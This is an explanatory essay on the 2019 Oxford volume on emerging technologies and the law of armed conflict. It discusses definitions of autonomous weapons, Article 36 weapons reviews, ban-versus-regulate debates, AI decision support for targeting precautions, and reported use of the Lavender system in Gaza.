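# The Impact of Emerging Technologies on the Law of Armed Conflict (Jensen and Alcala, 2019): autonomous weapons, AI and the laws of war

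## The book and the rules of war it applies

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits how armed forces may fight. *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on the Law of Armed Conflict* (2019) collects twelve chapters on how that law applies to new military technology, from cyber operations to weapons that pick their own targets. Ronald T. P. Alcala, a US Army major, and Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor, edited it for Oxford University Press as the second volume of the Lieber Studies series.

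The *Lieber Studies* series belongs to the Lieber Institute, a centre for the study of law and war at the US Military Academy at West Point. The name recalls the Lieber Code, a set of orders on the conduct of war that the Union army issued in 1863 and that later shaped the Hague Regulations and the Geneva Conventions. The series' edited volumes come out of an annual workshop. They are not official publications, and their authors do not speak for the academy, the Army or the Department of Defense. The book still has ties to the military, as a brigadier general wrote the foreword and three of the chapter authors appear under a military rank.

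The book has three parts, on compliance and accountability, on precautions, and on distinction. Six chapters bear most directly on decisions that machines make or inform. Rebecca Crootof asks when a new weapon needs new law. Laura Dickinson asks who answers for an unlawful attack when a machine chose the target, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), a chapter that circulated in draft before the book came out. Jensen and Alan Hickey argue that better technology should raise the standard of care that attackers owe civilians. Peter Margulies thinks AI can help armed forces meet that standard, while Sean Watts warns that precautions have military and legal drawbacks. Michael Meier considers whether drones, autonomous weapons and cyber capabilities are reason to rethink the line between combatants and civilians. Laurie Blank writes about judging compliance when a weapon masks its own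 effects, and Geoffrey Corn about how soldiers apply the proportionality rule. Both chapters provide legal groundwork for the rest.

The other four chapters are less closely related to the subject, judging by the Lieber Institute's *Volume 2 Chapter Abstracts*. Matthew King asks when a civilian expert who supports military operations becomes a direct participant in the fighting. William Banks describes the poor fit between concepts made for physical destruction and cyber operations, which more often corrupt or steal data than injure anyone. Gary Corn and Peter Pascucci examine when a concealed cyber operation crosses from lawful trickery into perfidy, the crime of betraying an enemy's trust in the protection of the law. Sephora Sultana and Hitoshi Nasu ask the same question about technology that could make soldiers invisible.

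### The rules on attacks

The fullest statement of the rules is *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. More than 170 states have joined it, according to Buchan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*. The United States and Israel have not. Much of the law on attacks still binds them as custom, meaning rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. But the treaty's exact wording does not bind the United States, whose position differs on some points, including weapons review.

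The first rule is distinction. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must presume that they are. An object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge may therefore be a lawful target while an enemy column is heading for it and an unlawful one a week later, even if the bridge itself is unchanged.

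Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including any attack with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. An attack can therefore violate this rule because of the weapon's nature, no matter who uses it.

Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol gives no numerical standard for weighing lives against advantage. Geoffrey Corn lists the resulting arguments over what counts as an advantage, how to value it, and when a commander who knowingly inflicts civilian harm has inflicted too much.

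Article 57 sets out the precautions that put these prohibitions into practice. It first requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if they expect that harm to be excessive. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances of the time, including military considerations. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances rule it out. If several targets would yield a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. An attack must also be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The article does not say who must do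 this, and in 1977 the drafters could assume it would be a person.

Under all these rules, whether an attack is lawful depends on what the attacker could reasonably know beforehand, as the treaty's words "expected" and "anticipated" show. Suppose analysts watch an arms depot for two days and see no civilians, a pilot bombs it, and a family sheltering in the cellar dies. The deaths alone do not make the attack unlawful. But if the analysts had seen the family go in, and the commander had ordered the strike despite thinking the depot nearly worthless, the commander would have broken the rule even if the bomb had failed to explode and nobody had died. Blank calls judging attacks by their results "incorrect as a matter of law", although she notes the influence of this approach on the media and advocacy groups.

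Corn describes the proportionality rule in terms of what the attacker anticipates. On its own, that would favor a commander who never checked for civilians and so anticipated no harm to them. The duty to verify targets mostly prevents this, because a commander who skips a feasible check has already breached Article 57. With an autonomous weapon, the person who activates it must judge proportionality earlier, by anticipating the results of attacks on targets that nobody has selected yet.

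### The review of new weapons

Article 36 also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine, before using it, whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The state should abandon a weapon whose use would be unlawful in all circumstances, but it can adopt one that would be unlawful only in some if it restricts how the weapon is used. For example, it might allow a weapon at sea but prohibit it in towns.

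Few countries are known to carry out weapons reviews, and Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than twenty. The treaty prescribes no procedure, so a state can use a standing committee or a single defence official, and reviews usually stay secret. Among states outside the treaty, Buchan finds that only Israel and the United States conduct reviews. The United States does so as a matter of its own policy and expressly denies that Article 36 reflects customary law.

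The American practice is also narrower, since it covers weapons and weapon systems but not other means of warfare. The difference affects decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions but leave the decision to a person. Buchan argues that such software is a means of warfare whenever it informs targeting, so a party to the Protocol must review it. The American rule would cover it only as part of a weapon system.

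AI makes the review harder. A system may reliably distinguish combatants from civilians in tests without anyone being able to explain how, in which case its compliance may be, in Buchan's words, "more luck than judgement". The training data may not resemble the place where the system is used. An enemy may alter a school bus's appearance so that the software classifies it as a military transport. A system that keeps learning in the field may come to differ from the version reviewers approved, so Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. Buchan thinks a new review is needed only after a material change, which leaves the problem of detecting changes the software makes to itself. Reviewers who still have doubts can restrict a system to defence, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to use under direct human control. Dickinson's survey of existing systems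 suggests that armed forces already do much the same. More than thirty countries use autonomous defences, mostly in fixed positions and simple environments, and mostly against objects rather than people.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

There is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. An often-quoted one comes from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the US Department of Defense directive that sets its policy on the subject. Under this definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from a human operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A weapon that a person supervises and can override still counts as autonomous, because it can fire without that person's consent. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that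 a revised directive kept the 2012 definition, except that it dropped the word "human" before "operator". In 2026 the White House ordered another update.

The two American categories overlap because "autonomous" depends on what a weapon can do and "semi-autonomous" on what its users intend. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, as an example of a weapon that fits both definitions. It can run an entire mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target.

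Dickinson also quotes a looser definition from a 2011 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body most closely tied to the Geneva Conventions. It describes an autonomous weapon as one that can detect a particular type of target and then fire, functioning in a "self-contained and independent manner" even if a person deploys it. This definition would cover many weapons that are merely automated.

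Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* sorted weapons by their degree of human control. A weapon with a human "in the loop" uses force only on a person's command. With a human "on the loop", the weapon acts on its own while a person supervises and can override it. With a human "out of the loop", it acts without any human input. The report also treated "on the loop" weapons as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter in practice.

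In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, the law professors Anderson and Waxman (2017) read the American and Human Rights Watch definitions as both depending on whether a human operator can realistically override the machine as it selects and engages targets. This fits poorly with the Pentagon's text, under which a weapon can be autonomous even if a human can override it. Their reading of "select" as "selection among" targets is more useful, since it requires some kind of computation that picks one thing over another. They also doubt that any sharp line will hold, because there are many intermediate designs between a machine that alerts a gunner and one that fires unless the gunner objects. They would examine systems case by case.

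Whether an antipersonnel landmine counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what "select" means. A mine explodes without anyone approving or supervising the detonation, so if a footstep on a pressure plate counts as selection, the mine is an autonomous weapon. The Red Cross wording comes close to including it. Anderson and Waxman exclude it because a mine is merely triggered and cannot be aimed, while the Pentagon's directive simply states that it does not apply to mines. Excluding mines makes sense in a debate about software, but critics fear that autonomous weapons will share the mine's main legal defect, which is that it cannot distinguish a soldier from a child.

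Phalanx, the US Navy's close-range ship defence, automatically detects and shoots down incoming missiles. Under the American definition, it is autonomous when it fires without waiting for an operator, and human-supervised if the crew can stop it. The directive allows such weapons to go through the ordinary approval procedure if they defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attack and do not select humans as targets. Autonomous weapons outside the permitted uses need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. On the Human Rights Watch scale, Phalanx is at best a human-on-the-loop weapon, because such defences often leave a person only a brief moment to intervene. The law of targeting is easy to apply here because an incoming missile is plainly a military objective and the open sea usually holds few civilians.

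The Israeli Harpy, a drone that has existed since the early 1990s, is harder to classify. It searches for enemy radar signals and dives onto their source. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's technical definition, but this depends on what "specific target groups" means. If an operator who sends a Harpy against the enemy's air-defence radars has selected a group, the weapon is semi-autonomous. The Pentagon's examples, such as a particular formation of tanks, suggest a narrower meaning of "group". Anderson and Waxman's test is also hard to apply, because homing on whichever matching signal appears might be selection among targets or only a very sophisticated trigger.

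However the Harpy is classified, the rules matter more for it than for Phalanx, because people may live near a radar on land. The Harpy recognises a radar by its signal, which doesn't show whether civilians are nearby. Anderson and Waxman wrote in 2017 that no existing weapon could estimate civilian harm when choosing targets. Whoever launches a Harpy therefore has to estimate that harm in advance for every radar it might find.

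## Whether autonomous weapons need new law

In her chapter, Rebecca Crootof considers whether a new weapon needs new rules and whether it needs them now. Someone can believe that new rules are needed but should wait, because rules written before anyone has used a weapon may rest on bad guesses about it. According to the Lieber Institute's abstract, she weighs three strategies. A precautionary ban prohibits the weapon before armed forces come to rely on it. Under a wait-and-see approach, states apply the general rules and add to them only if experience exposes a problem. Proactive regulation limits how forces may use the weapon without prohibiting it.

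The chapter also reviews how technology disrupts law, and Crootof's other work gives the example of analogies that break down. Lawyers usually handle something new by treating it as something they already have rules for. According to an article on Just Security, they mostly treat autonomous weapon systems as either weapons or combatants. Neither fits well, because an ordinary weapon such as a rifle does not choose whom to shoot, and a machine, unlike a combatant, cannot stand trial for shooting the wrong person. Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, adds that such comparisons make it harder to imagine how the technology might develop. She concludes that "new supplemental law is needed".

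Her conclusion is more convincing for some rules than for others. Rules about who is responsible for a weapon depend on what kind of thing the weapon is, so they may well need supplementing. But the prohibition on attacking civilians applies equally to swords, muskets, bombers and robots, as the legal scholar Marco Longobardo observes in a passage quoted in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020).

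### Ban, wait or regulate

States can most easily agree to ban a weapon before their armies have bought it and planned around it. An early ban also protects people whom the weapon would otherwise harm while states gained experience with it. But Jensen (2015) argued in *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling* that early bans have a poor record. The Lateran Council of 1139 tried to ban the crossbow, which let a peasant kill an expensively trained knight, but armies went on using it. States did later prohibit or restrict exploding bullets, poison gas and landmines, but generally after seeing them in use. Jensen thinks existing law is enough to guide states in the meantime, because it determines which designs they could lawfully use.

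Jensen's main example is the balloon. Delegates to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 considered a complete ban on launching projectiles from balloons but settled for a five-year moratorium so that states could study the technology. The 1907 conference renewed it until the end of the next conference. Germany, Russia and France did not sign, the First World War prevented a third conference, and the restriction lapsed in practice because it bound states only if their opponents were also bound. Jensen reads this as a sensible pause, after which states found they could bomb lawfully from the air. A gloomier reading is also possible, since the moratorium failed in the first war that tested it and the general rules did not prevent the bombing of London.

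Supporters of an early ban have a better precedent in blinding lasers. In 1995 states added a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as landmines. The protocol, in force since 1998, prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Jensen accepts that this ban succeeded very early in the weapon's development, though he considers it a rare exception. In a 2015 report, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic offered the protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, agreed that new regulation was needed but thought the report had overlooked crucial differences between the two kinds of weapon.

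Autonomous weapons seem to differ from blinding lasers in two important ways. First, the laser protocol prohibits designing a weapon to cause one particular injury, whereas autonomy is a way of controlling a weapon, and similar software might steer a torpedo towards a submarine or a drone towards a person. Second, an army without blinding lasers has many other ways to stop a soldier, but a ship without automatic defences may have no other way to stop a salvo of missiles. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015), which draws on the history of weapons law, lists effectiveness among the qualities that make a weapon easy or hard to regulate, along with its novelty and whether forces have deployed it.

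The protocol is also oddly narrow. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out that international law forbids a laser designed to blind a soldier but permits one that incinerates him, if its users otherwise obey the law. The ban still spares people one kind of injury, so this anomaly is little reason to regret it, but it is a reason to be careful about writing a rule around a single imagined device.

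Watts found that states mostly wait to learn what a weapon does before they legislate. Until then, only general principles restrain it, and Watts thinks their ambiguity has greatly limited their effect. One principle prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. An 1874 declaration applied it to weapons "calculated to cause" such suffering, which suggests deliberate design. The English text of the 1899 Hague Regulations uses "of a nature to cause", which could cover weapons whose makers never intended such suffering. The experts who prepared the 1977 Protocols all accepted the principle but could not agree on its scope.

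Proactive regulation seems the best fit for autonomous weapons, because the category includes such different machines. A treaty could limit the kinds of target, the area and the duration of an attack. Such limits could allow missile defence at sea but prohibit a drone that searches a town for people to attack. They would also avoid a hopeless attempt to keep armed forces from using a technology with many civilian uses altogether. However, drafters may write rules that fit only the machines they know, and even a well-drafted rule needs the consent of states that expect to gain from the weapon.

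### Whether the law requires human judgement

The main argument for new law is that existing law requires human judgement in an attack and machines cannot supply it. On this view, existing law cannot govern weapons that attack on their own.

The conclusion does not follow, because if both premises are true, existing law already governs such attacks by prohibiting them. Britain took a similar position at the Geneva talks in 2019, saying that weapons unable to meet the legal standards would "remain incapable of legal use". The premises matter mainly because they determine what is lawful now, though a new treaty might still be worth having to make the prohibition explicit and harder to evade.

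Jensen's 2020 article rejects the claim that the law requires human judgement. He reads Article 57, on precautions, as prescribing an analysis but leaving open who or what performs it. Going through the article clause by clause, he argues that states may field a weapon that selects its own targets only if it can verify them, weigh expected civilian harm and break off an attack when circumstances change. He accepts that choosing the least dangerous of several targets "inherently requires judgment", but concludes only that the machine must be able to choose correctly. He proposes the "best application possible" of the law as the standard, instead of the best "humanly possible".

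The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads the same rules as requiring "context-specific judgements" by the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks, and says any AI they use must leave them able to make those judgements. Greece and Germany also told the Geneva talks that the law requires a degree of human control. Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, gave the American view in 2019 when he said that human control can be a useful means of following the law but should not be "an end in itself". Jensen infers from the disagreement that no such requirement exists. The inference works for customary law, which depends on broad agreement among states, but it is weaker for a treaty, because parties can disagree about what a treaty requires even when it does require something.

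The wording of Article 57 is also a problem for Jensen. Its main duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which he reads broadly to include commanders who send an autonomous weapon into battle as well as whoever launches it. Those people must then verify the target and weigh the harm. They may be able to rely on a machine to do this, as they already rely on radar, but they need good grounds for trusting it in that place and at that time. Deciding whether they have such grounds takes human judgement, even though the decision is about the machine and comes before anyone knows the exact target. Jensen makes a good case that nobody has to approve each target, but he does not show that an attack could be lawful without any human judgement.

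Merel Ekelhof, a researcher whom Jensen cites, gives an example of how little one person may control in an ordinary attack. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer approves a target, and an F-16 pilot flies out to bomb it, but bad weather hides it. The pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer, which suggests when to release the weapon, and the bomb's guidance system. He or she does not gather intelligence or make a legal assessment. Ekelhof concludes that control in modern targeting is spread across an organisation. She is right, and this is a decisive reason not to require the person who releases the weapon to judge the target personally. But somebody in her example had examined that particular target, and perhaps nobody has when an autonomous weapon searches an area for anything matching a description.

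Crootof has noted that states don't agree on who must exercise control. It might be the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the one who orders a particular attack, or the soldier who carries it out. Because states mean different things by "human control", their agreement on it settles little. This is a strong argument for new law, even if existing law has no gap.

### Whether machines can apply the rules

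Michael Meier's abstract lists lethal autonomous weapons among the technologies already testing the rule of distinction. Geoffrey Corn's abstract is about how soldiers' duty to obey orders fits with proportionality, and it does not mention machines. Corn separates attacks that staff plan deliberately from "dynamic targeting", where forces strike targets that emerge during an operation, and says that each needs a different approach to applying proportionality. An autonomous weapon mixes the two, since people plan the launch but the weapon finds its target later. Corn's concern with obedience is also relevant, because a soldier who sees children beside the target can refuse to fire, while an autonomous weapon can do so only if its makers have given it the means.

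*Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* (2019), by Lieutenant Colonel Alan Schuller of the US Marine Corps, gives the fullest account of what machines can and cannot do here. Schuller argues that AI needs goals that people can express in numbers. "Do not kill more than five civilians" meets that requirement if the machine can recognise a civilian, but designers can only approximate "Do the right thing" with a measurable substitute.

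Schuller's example of a favourable case for autonomous weapons is an unmanned submarine that hunts enemy submarines. It combines intercepted signals, acoustic signatures and underwater movements, rules out sea life and friendly vessels, and calculates a level of certainty that the object is an enemy submarine. It attacks if that level exceeds a threshold people have set. Fixed rules can stop it from attacking in a harbour or near an unidentified vessel. Whether the object is an enemy submarine is a factual question, and few civilians travel at that depth. Whether a person in a city is a fighter is also a factual question, but it is much harder to answer because fighters and civilians mix and human behaviour is ambiguous.

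His unfavourable case is "Surrender Bot", an imaginary robot that enters buildings ahead of the troops and learns which uses of its laser make enemies surrender. Sometimes it kills at once, and sometimes it wounds a man so that his screams will persuade the others to give up. It never attacks anyone who has surrendered or is already wounded, yet it may be causing unnecessary suffering, and its designers have no number for how much suffering is necessary. They could restrict it to killing instantly or waiting, but it would then lose most of the advantage of learning. If they give it more freedom, they have to assume it may do anything they have not specifically forbidden.

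Proportionality falls between these cases. Schuller says that most military leaders would refuse to bomb an orphanage to kill one soldier on its roof, and that an army forbidden to risk a single civilian would lose. People disagree about where the limit lies between those extremes. Schuller thinks proportionality may still be easier to quantify than unnecessary suffering, and he does not conclude that setting a limit is impossible. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian is more doubtful, because a system that learns from examples needs precise labels. He suggests that the legal terms may be deliberately vague, to leave room for context and for later argument about whether a decision was right.

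Since Schuller wrote, people have begun giving AI models instructions in ordinary language, so a designer could tell a model to avoid excessive civilian harm without first turning "excessive" into a number. That removes an obstacle to building the weapon, but before approving it, reviewers would still need some way to decide whether the model's answers were good enough in cases where experienced officers disagree.

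Schuller calls judging the lawfulness of force "by definition a human task" and does not think machines should take it over. He argues that the law already forbids a system with so much authority and capability that people cannot reasonably predict whether they can use it lawfully. On this view, the submarine hunter could be lawful and Surrender Bot probably could not, and no new treaty is needed to distinguish them.

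Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and stays calm. Real soldiers decide under fear, anger and time pressure, and they make predictable mistakes. His point is fair, and it means machines should not be held to a standard of perfection, but it does not show that any particular machine does better than a real soldier. A fault in shared software can also make every copy of a weapon repeat the same mistake, while a frightened soldier's error usually affects only his own actions.

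### Whether compliance would be enough

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argued in 2025 that compliance with the law of armed conflict would not be enough, even if an autonomous weapon followed the rules at least as well as soldiers do. The ICRC has long held a related ethical position, that people must retain "human agency and intention" in decisions to use force. These objections concern what the law should be, so Jensen's reading of Article 57 does not answer them. He acknowledged in 2015 that moral or policy reasons might prove decisive and lead to a ban, but denied that the law of armed conflict was a good basis for one.

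The disagreement depends on whether a human decision to kill has value apart from its results. If it doesn't, requiring human control leads to more deaths whenever a machine would have been more accurate. Otherwise, states have to decide how many additional deaths they would accept to keep the decision human, a question supporters of human control seldom address directly. Until someone shows that machines are more accurate in places where civilians live, the choice there remains hypothetical, and caution has less of a downside.

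Craig Martin argued in 2025 for changing the proportionality rule itself. The rule is a natural candidate for reform because lawyers apply it by asking what a reasonable military commander would have decided, and it is unclear what that means when software is used to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The law professor Masahiro Kurosaki thinks the standard could adapt, because he sees nothing that ties proportionality to a commander's judgement. A new standard could not simply be a fixed limit on civilian deaths, because five deaths might be defensible in an attack on a headquarters but not in an attack on a lone sentry.

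### American policy and the treaty talks

Armed forces are fielding autonomous weapons while this debate continues. Besides the ship defences already described, examples include the US Army's land-based version of Phalanx, which shoots down rockets and shells, and a newer model of the Israeli Harpy, which can circle for up to nine hours over an area that people have chosen. At the treaty talks in November 2026, Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said that forces were deploying autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield, including AI used in targeting.

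The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Dickinson's draft chapter wrongly describes the directive as a temporary ban; even weapons outside its permitted uses could go ahead with senior approval. The 2023 revision kept that approach. "Appropriate" can be interpreted broadly, and the directive does not require a person to approve each target. It is also only policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without consulting any other state.

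International talks have moved slowly. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on the critical elements of a treaty. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November for their seventh review conference. During the meeting, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. By the conference's halfway point, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

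The conference works by consensus, so the support of 98 states was not enough. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. A Japanese news report, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), adds that the expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will itself recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

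So most of the states that spoke up for new law answered Crootof's second question by calling for it now, but the procedure has delayed it until perhaps after 2028. The Just Security article that criticised the weapon and combatant analogies also argued that states would do better to make new law in a different forum. Supporters of a ban on antipersonnel mines did this in 1997 by concluding a treaty outside the convention, though neither Russia nor the United States joined it.

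## How AI changes the duty to take precautions

The treaty talks concern weapons that attack without a person's approval, but armed forces also use AI to advise the people who approve attacks. Peter Margulies argues in his chapter that the debate over autonomous weapons has obscured how much such advice could help protect civilians. To obey the law, planners often need to know what a possible target is doing, which protected people and buildings are nearby, and what may be distorting their own judgement. Margulies calls AI that supplies this knowledge situational awareness technology (SAT). According to the Lieber Institute's abstract, he expects SAT to make the choice of targets and estimates of civilian harm more accurate.

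Armed forces already try to avoid mistakes by taking more time or consulting more senior officers. Margulies finds that contingency, imperfect information and confirmation bias limit these precautions. Contingency means that circumstances can change after a check, as when civilians arrive after the analysts have finished. Delay alone can't solve the problem of imperfect information, because an officer who waits another hour still won't learn a fact that nobody is collecting. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A general briefed by staff who are already convinced may come to share their belief.

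### Three kinds of safeguard

Margulies gives situational awareness technology (SAT) three roles. Gatekeeper SAT makes sure that operators have the information they need, cancellation SAT responds to unexpected events, and behavioural SAT checks the targeting process itself for flaws. To see how they might work, suppose a commander's staff suspect that an armed group is building rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a town. An informant has pointed out the warehouse, and drone video shows strong heat from the roof and trucks coming and going at night. The staff plan to bomb it at four in the morning.

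Gatekeeper SAT would hold up the plan until the file was complete. In this case it finds that the newest satellite image is five months old and that a clinic has since registered at the address next door. The staff order new images and switch to a smaller bomb. But the software can search only the records it has, so it would miss an unregistered clinic. It would also pass a complete file that contained wrong information, such as a lie from the informant.

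Cancellation SAT would monitor the site after approval. If forty people lined up outside the warehouse minutes before the strike, it would detect them and alert the crew, who could call off the attack. It would miss a family already asleep inside, and it could do nothing once the bomb was too close to divert. If it raised too many false alarms, crews would learn to ignore it.

Behavioural SAT would examine the staff's reasoning and find that the analysts had accepted every observation that fitted a rocket workshop and explained away the rest, including regular deliveries of flour. It would prompt them to consider what else produces heat and truck traffic before dawn, and they would realise that the warehouse is a bakery. However, developers would have to train such software on examples of good and bad reasoning. If they used past strikes that the force had wrongly recorded as successes, the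 software would learn to classify the same mistakes as good reasoning. The staff might also dismiss the prompt.

Much of the gatekeeper's work needs only a database and a firm rule. The behavioural role is much more ambitious, but it would be the most valuable here, because neither a complete file nor an empty street would have changed the staff's belief in the rocket workshop. Heller's account of how soldiers actually reason supports Margulies's view that this role is needed. It is less clear whether anyone can build a system to fill it, and a force that seldom investigates its mistakes will have few examples to train it on.

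### Whether better technology raises the standard

Jensen and Hickey consider what the law should require of forces that have tools like these. The law demands only feasible precautions, and in their abstract they attribute many current compliance problems to that limit. What is feasible depends on the means available, since an army without drones can't watch a building from the air for two days. New technology makes more checks feasible. They conclude that what the international community accepts as feasible should reflect how effective and easy to use the technology is.

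The early steps of the argument have good support. An expert committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal wrote in 2000 that commanders must set up an effective intelligence system and direct their forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets. The conclusion needs qualifying because a check may be technically possible but place too great a burden on the military. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) treats a precaution as feasible, and therefore required, if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military burden, such as delay, extra staff or more danger to the state's own troops.

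In one of Wolf's examples, a change to targeting software halves the number of wrong recommendations but makes the software slower. The change would prevent 100 errors in every 1,000 recommendations if 20% had been wrong before, but only five if 1% had been. A commander might have to accept the delay to prevent 100 errors but not to prevent five.

Jensen and Hickey's argument is strongest when a force already owns the technology. A commander who ignores a tool that works and takes little effort to use has not done everything feasible to verify the target. But the duty is only to verify the target, so a commander with better evidence from another source could leave the tool off.

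The case is weaker for a force that could buy the technology but hasn't. A colonel planning tonight's strike must verify the target but can't order new software. The duty of constant care is a more promising basis for an obligation to buy it. Asaf Lubin, a law professor, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of Care* that this duty applies in both peace and war, and that it covers gathering and managing data as well as attacking. A rich state that kept refusing a cheap and proven safeguard might then breach the duty. But it's a large step from a general duty of care to an obligation to buy particular equipment, and Lubin accepts that the duty's exact limits are uncertain.

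A force that doesn't have such technology and can't get it only has to make the checks it can. But as Wolf points out, no state can use military cost to excuse intentionally attacking civilian objects. The presumption of civilian status also binds poor armies, so an army that can't tell whether the people in a house are fighters has to hold its fire.

This means two enemies in the same war can owe civilians different amounts of care. It also gives a force an awkward incentive not to acquire the tools, because going without them could keep its obligations low.

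*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* similarly argues that AI will make vague parts of the targeting rules more objective. Wolf's error rates suggest how this could happen. Once a force has measured how often its software is wrong, a reviewer can ask what it did to reduce the errors, though outsiders can do so only if the force publishes the error rate.

### Watts's warning

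In *Law-of-war precautions*, Watts (2019) advises states to re-examine precautions and to temper public expectations about what they are willing and able to do. He traces how military information technology and the law on precautions grew at nearly the same time. He says states developed the legal duty and private commentators then expanded it. In his abstract, he acknowledges the technology's benefits but also describes its drawbacks and the "persistent obstacles" to knowing what is happening on a battlefield.

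Some obstacles to taking precautions are physical. *Precision Air Warfare* gives the example of the 1990–1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwaiti oil wells and the smoke hid targets from coalition aircraft. Smoke would still be an obstacle with more computing power, though other sensors may help. Strong air defences can also force an attacker to fire from further away than is ideal.

Watts is also concerned about the consequences of treating precautions as free-standing obligations, which a commander can breach even if the attack hits a lawful target and harms no civilian. Better technology could increase this legal exposure, because the systems that help a commander may also record every check that he or she could have made but didn't.

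His point about operational burdens is less persuasive, since the word "feasible" already allows for military considerations. Those burdens are a good reason not to adopt a stricter standard, but little reason to relax the present one. An article in War on the Rocks makes a similar reply to sceptics who think that large wars leave less room for precautions. Large wars also put more civilians at risk, so the humanitarian considerations grow along with the military ones. The problem of information is harder to answer, because valuing civilians more highly doesn't help anyone find out whether they are inside a building.

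All three chapters treat information as essential to protecting civilians and accept that technology can improve it, but they differ on how much. Margulies expects AI to correct much of the ignorance and bias in targeting, while Watts expects serious obstacles to remain. The sharper disagreement is over the law, where Jensen and Hickey want the accepted standard to rise, while Watts wants states to reconsider it and the public to expect less. Both views could be right for different tasks, since the standard could rise for checks that technology has made easy, such as confirming the date of an image, but stay where it is for those that remain hard, such as telling a fighter from a civilian in a crowded city.

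### Lavender and Where's Daddy

Israel reportedly used software for that hard task in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a decision-support system called Lavender in *+972 Magazine*. His sources said that it analysed information on most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents and rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for the same characteristics in everyone else. These characteristics reportedly included changing phones every few months, changing address often, and belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

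Anyone whose rating passed a threshold became a proposed target. According to the magazine, an operator then checked only that the person was male, because the armed groups had no known female operatives. A second program, Where's Daddy, tracked the men on the list and alerted operators when one reached his home, where he would then be attacked.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It says critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which its personnel verify targets just as they would without AI. Wolf uses the magazine's account as an illustration without assuming it is accurate.

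The two accounts have very different legal implications. If analysts investigated each person independently, Lavender produced leads, much as an informant does. If they checked only the person's sex, they would have caught the women the software wrongly proposed but none of the men it wrongly proposed. It's hard to see how that check could amount to doing everything feasible when an operator could at least have looked at some of the evidence behind the rating.

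Screening large numbers of people makes the problem worse. At a hypothetical error rate of one civilian in a hundred, such software would wrongly propose 20,000 civilians as targets in a population of two million civilians.

Frequently changing phones doesn't make anyone a lawful target. It is only weak evidence that a person may belong to an armed group. Wolf gives a hypothetical example in which a force combines many such signs into a profile, and 99% of people who match the whole profile are militants, but only half of all militants match it. To find the other half, a commander has to accept partial matches, which bring in more civilians. The people who choose the threshold for a match are therefore deciding how many civilians to endanger, and they do so before any operator sees a name.

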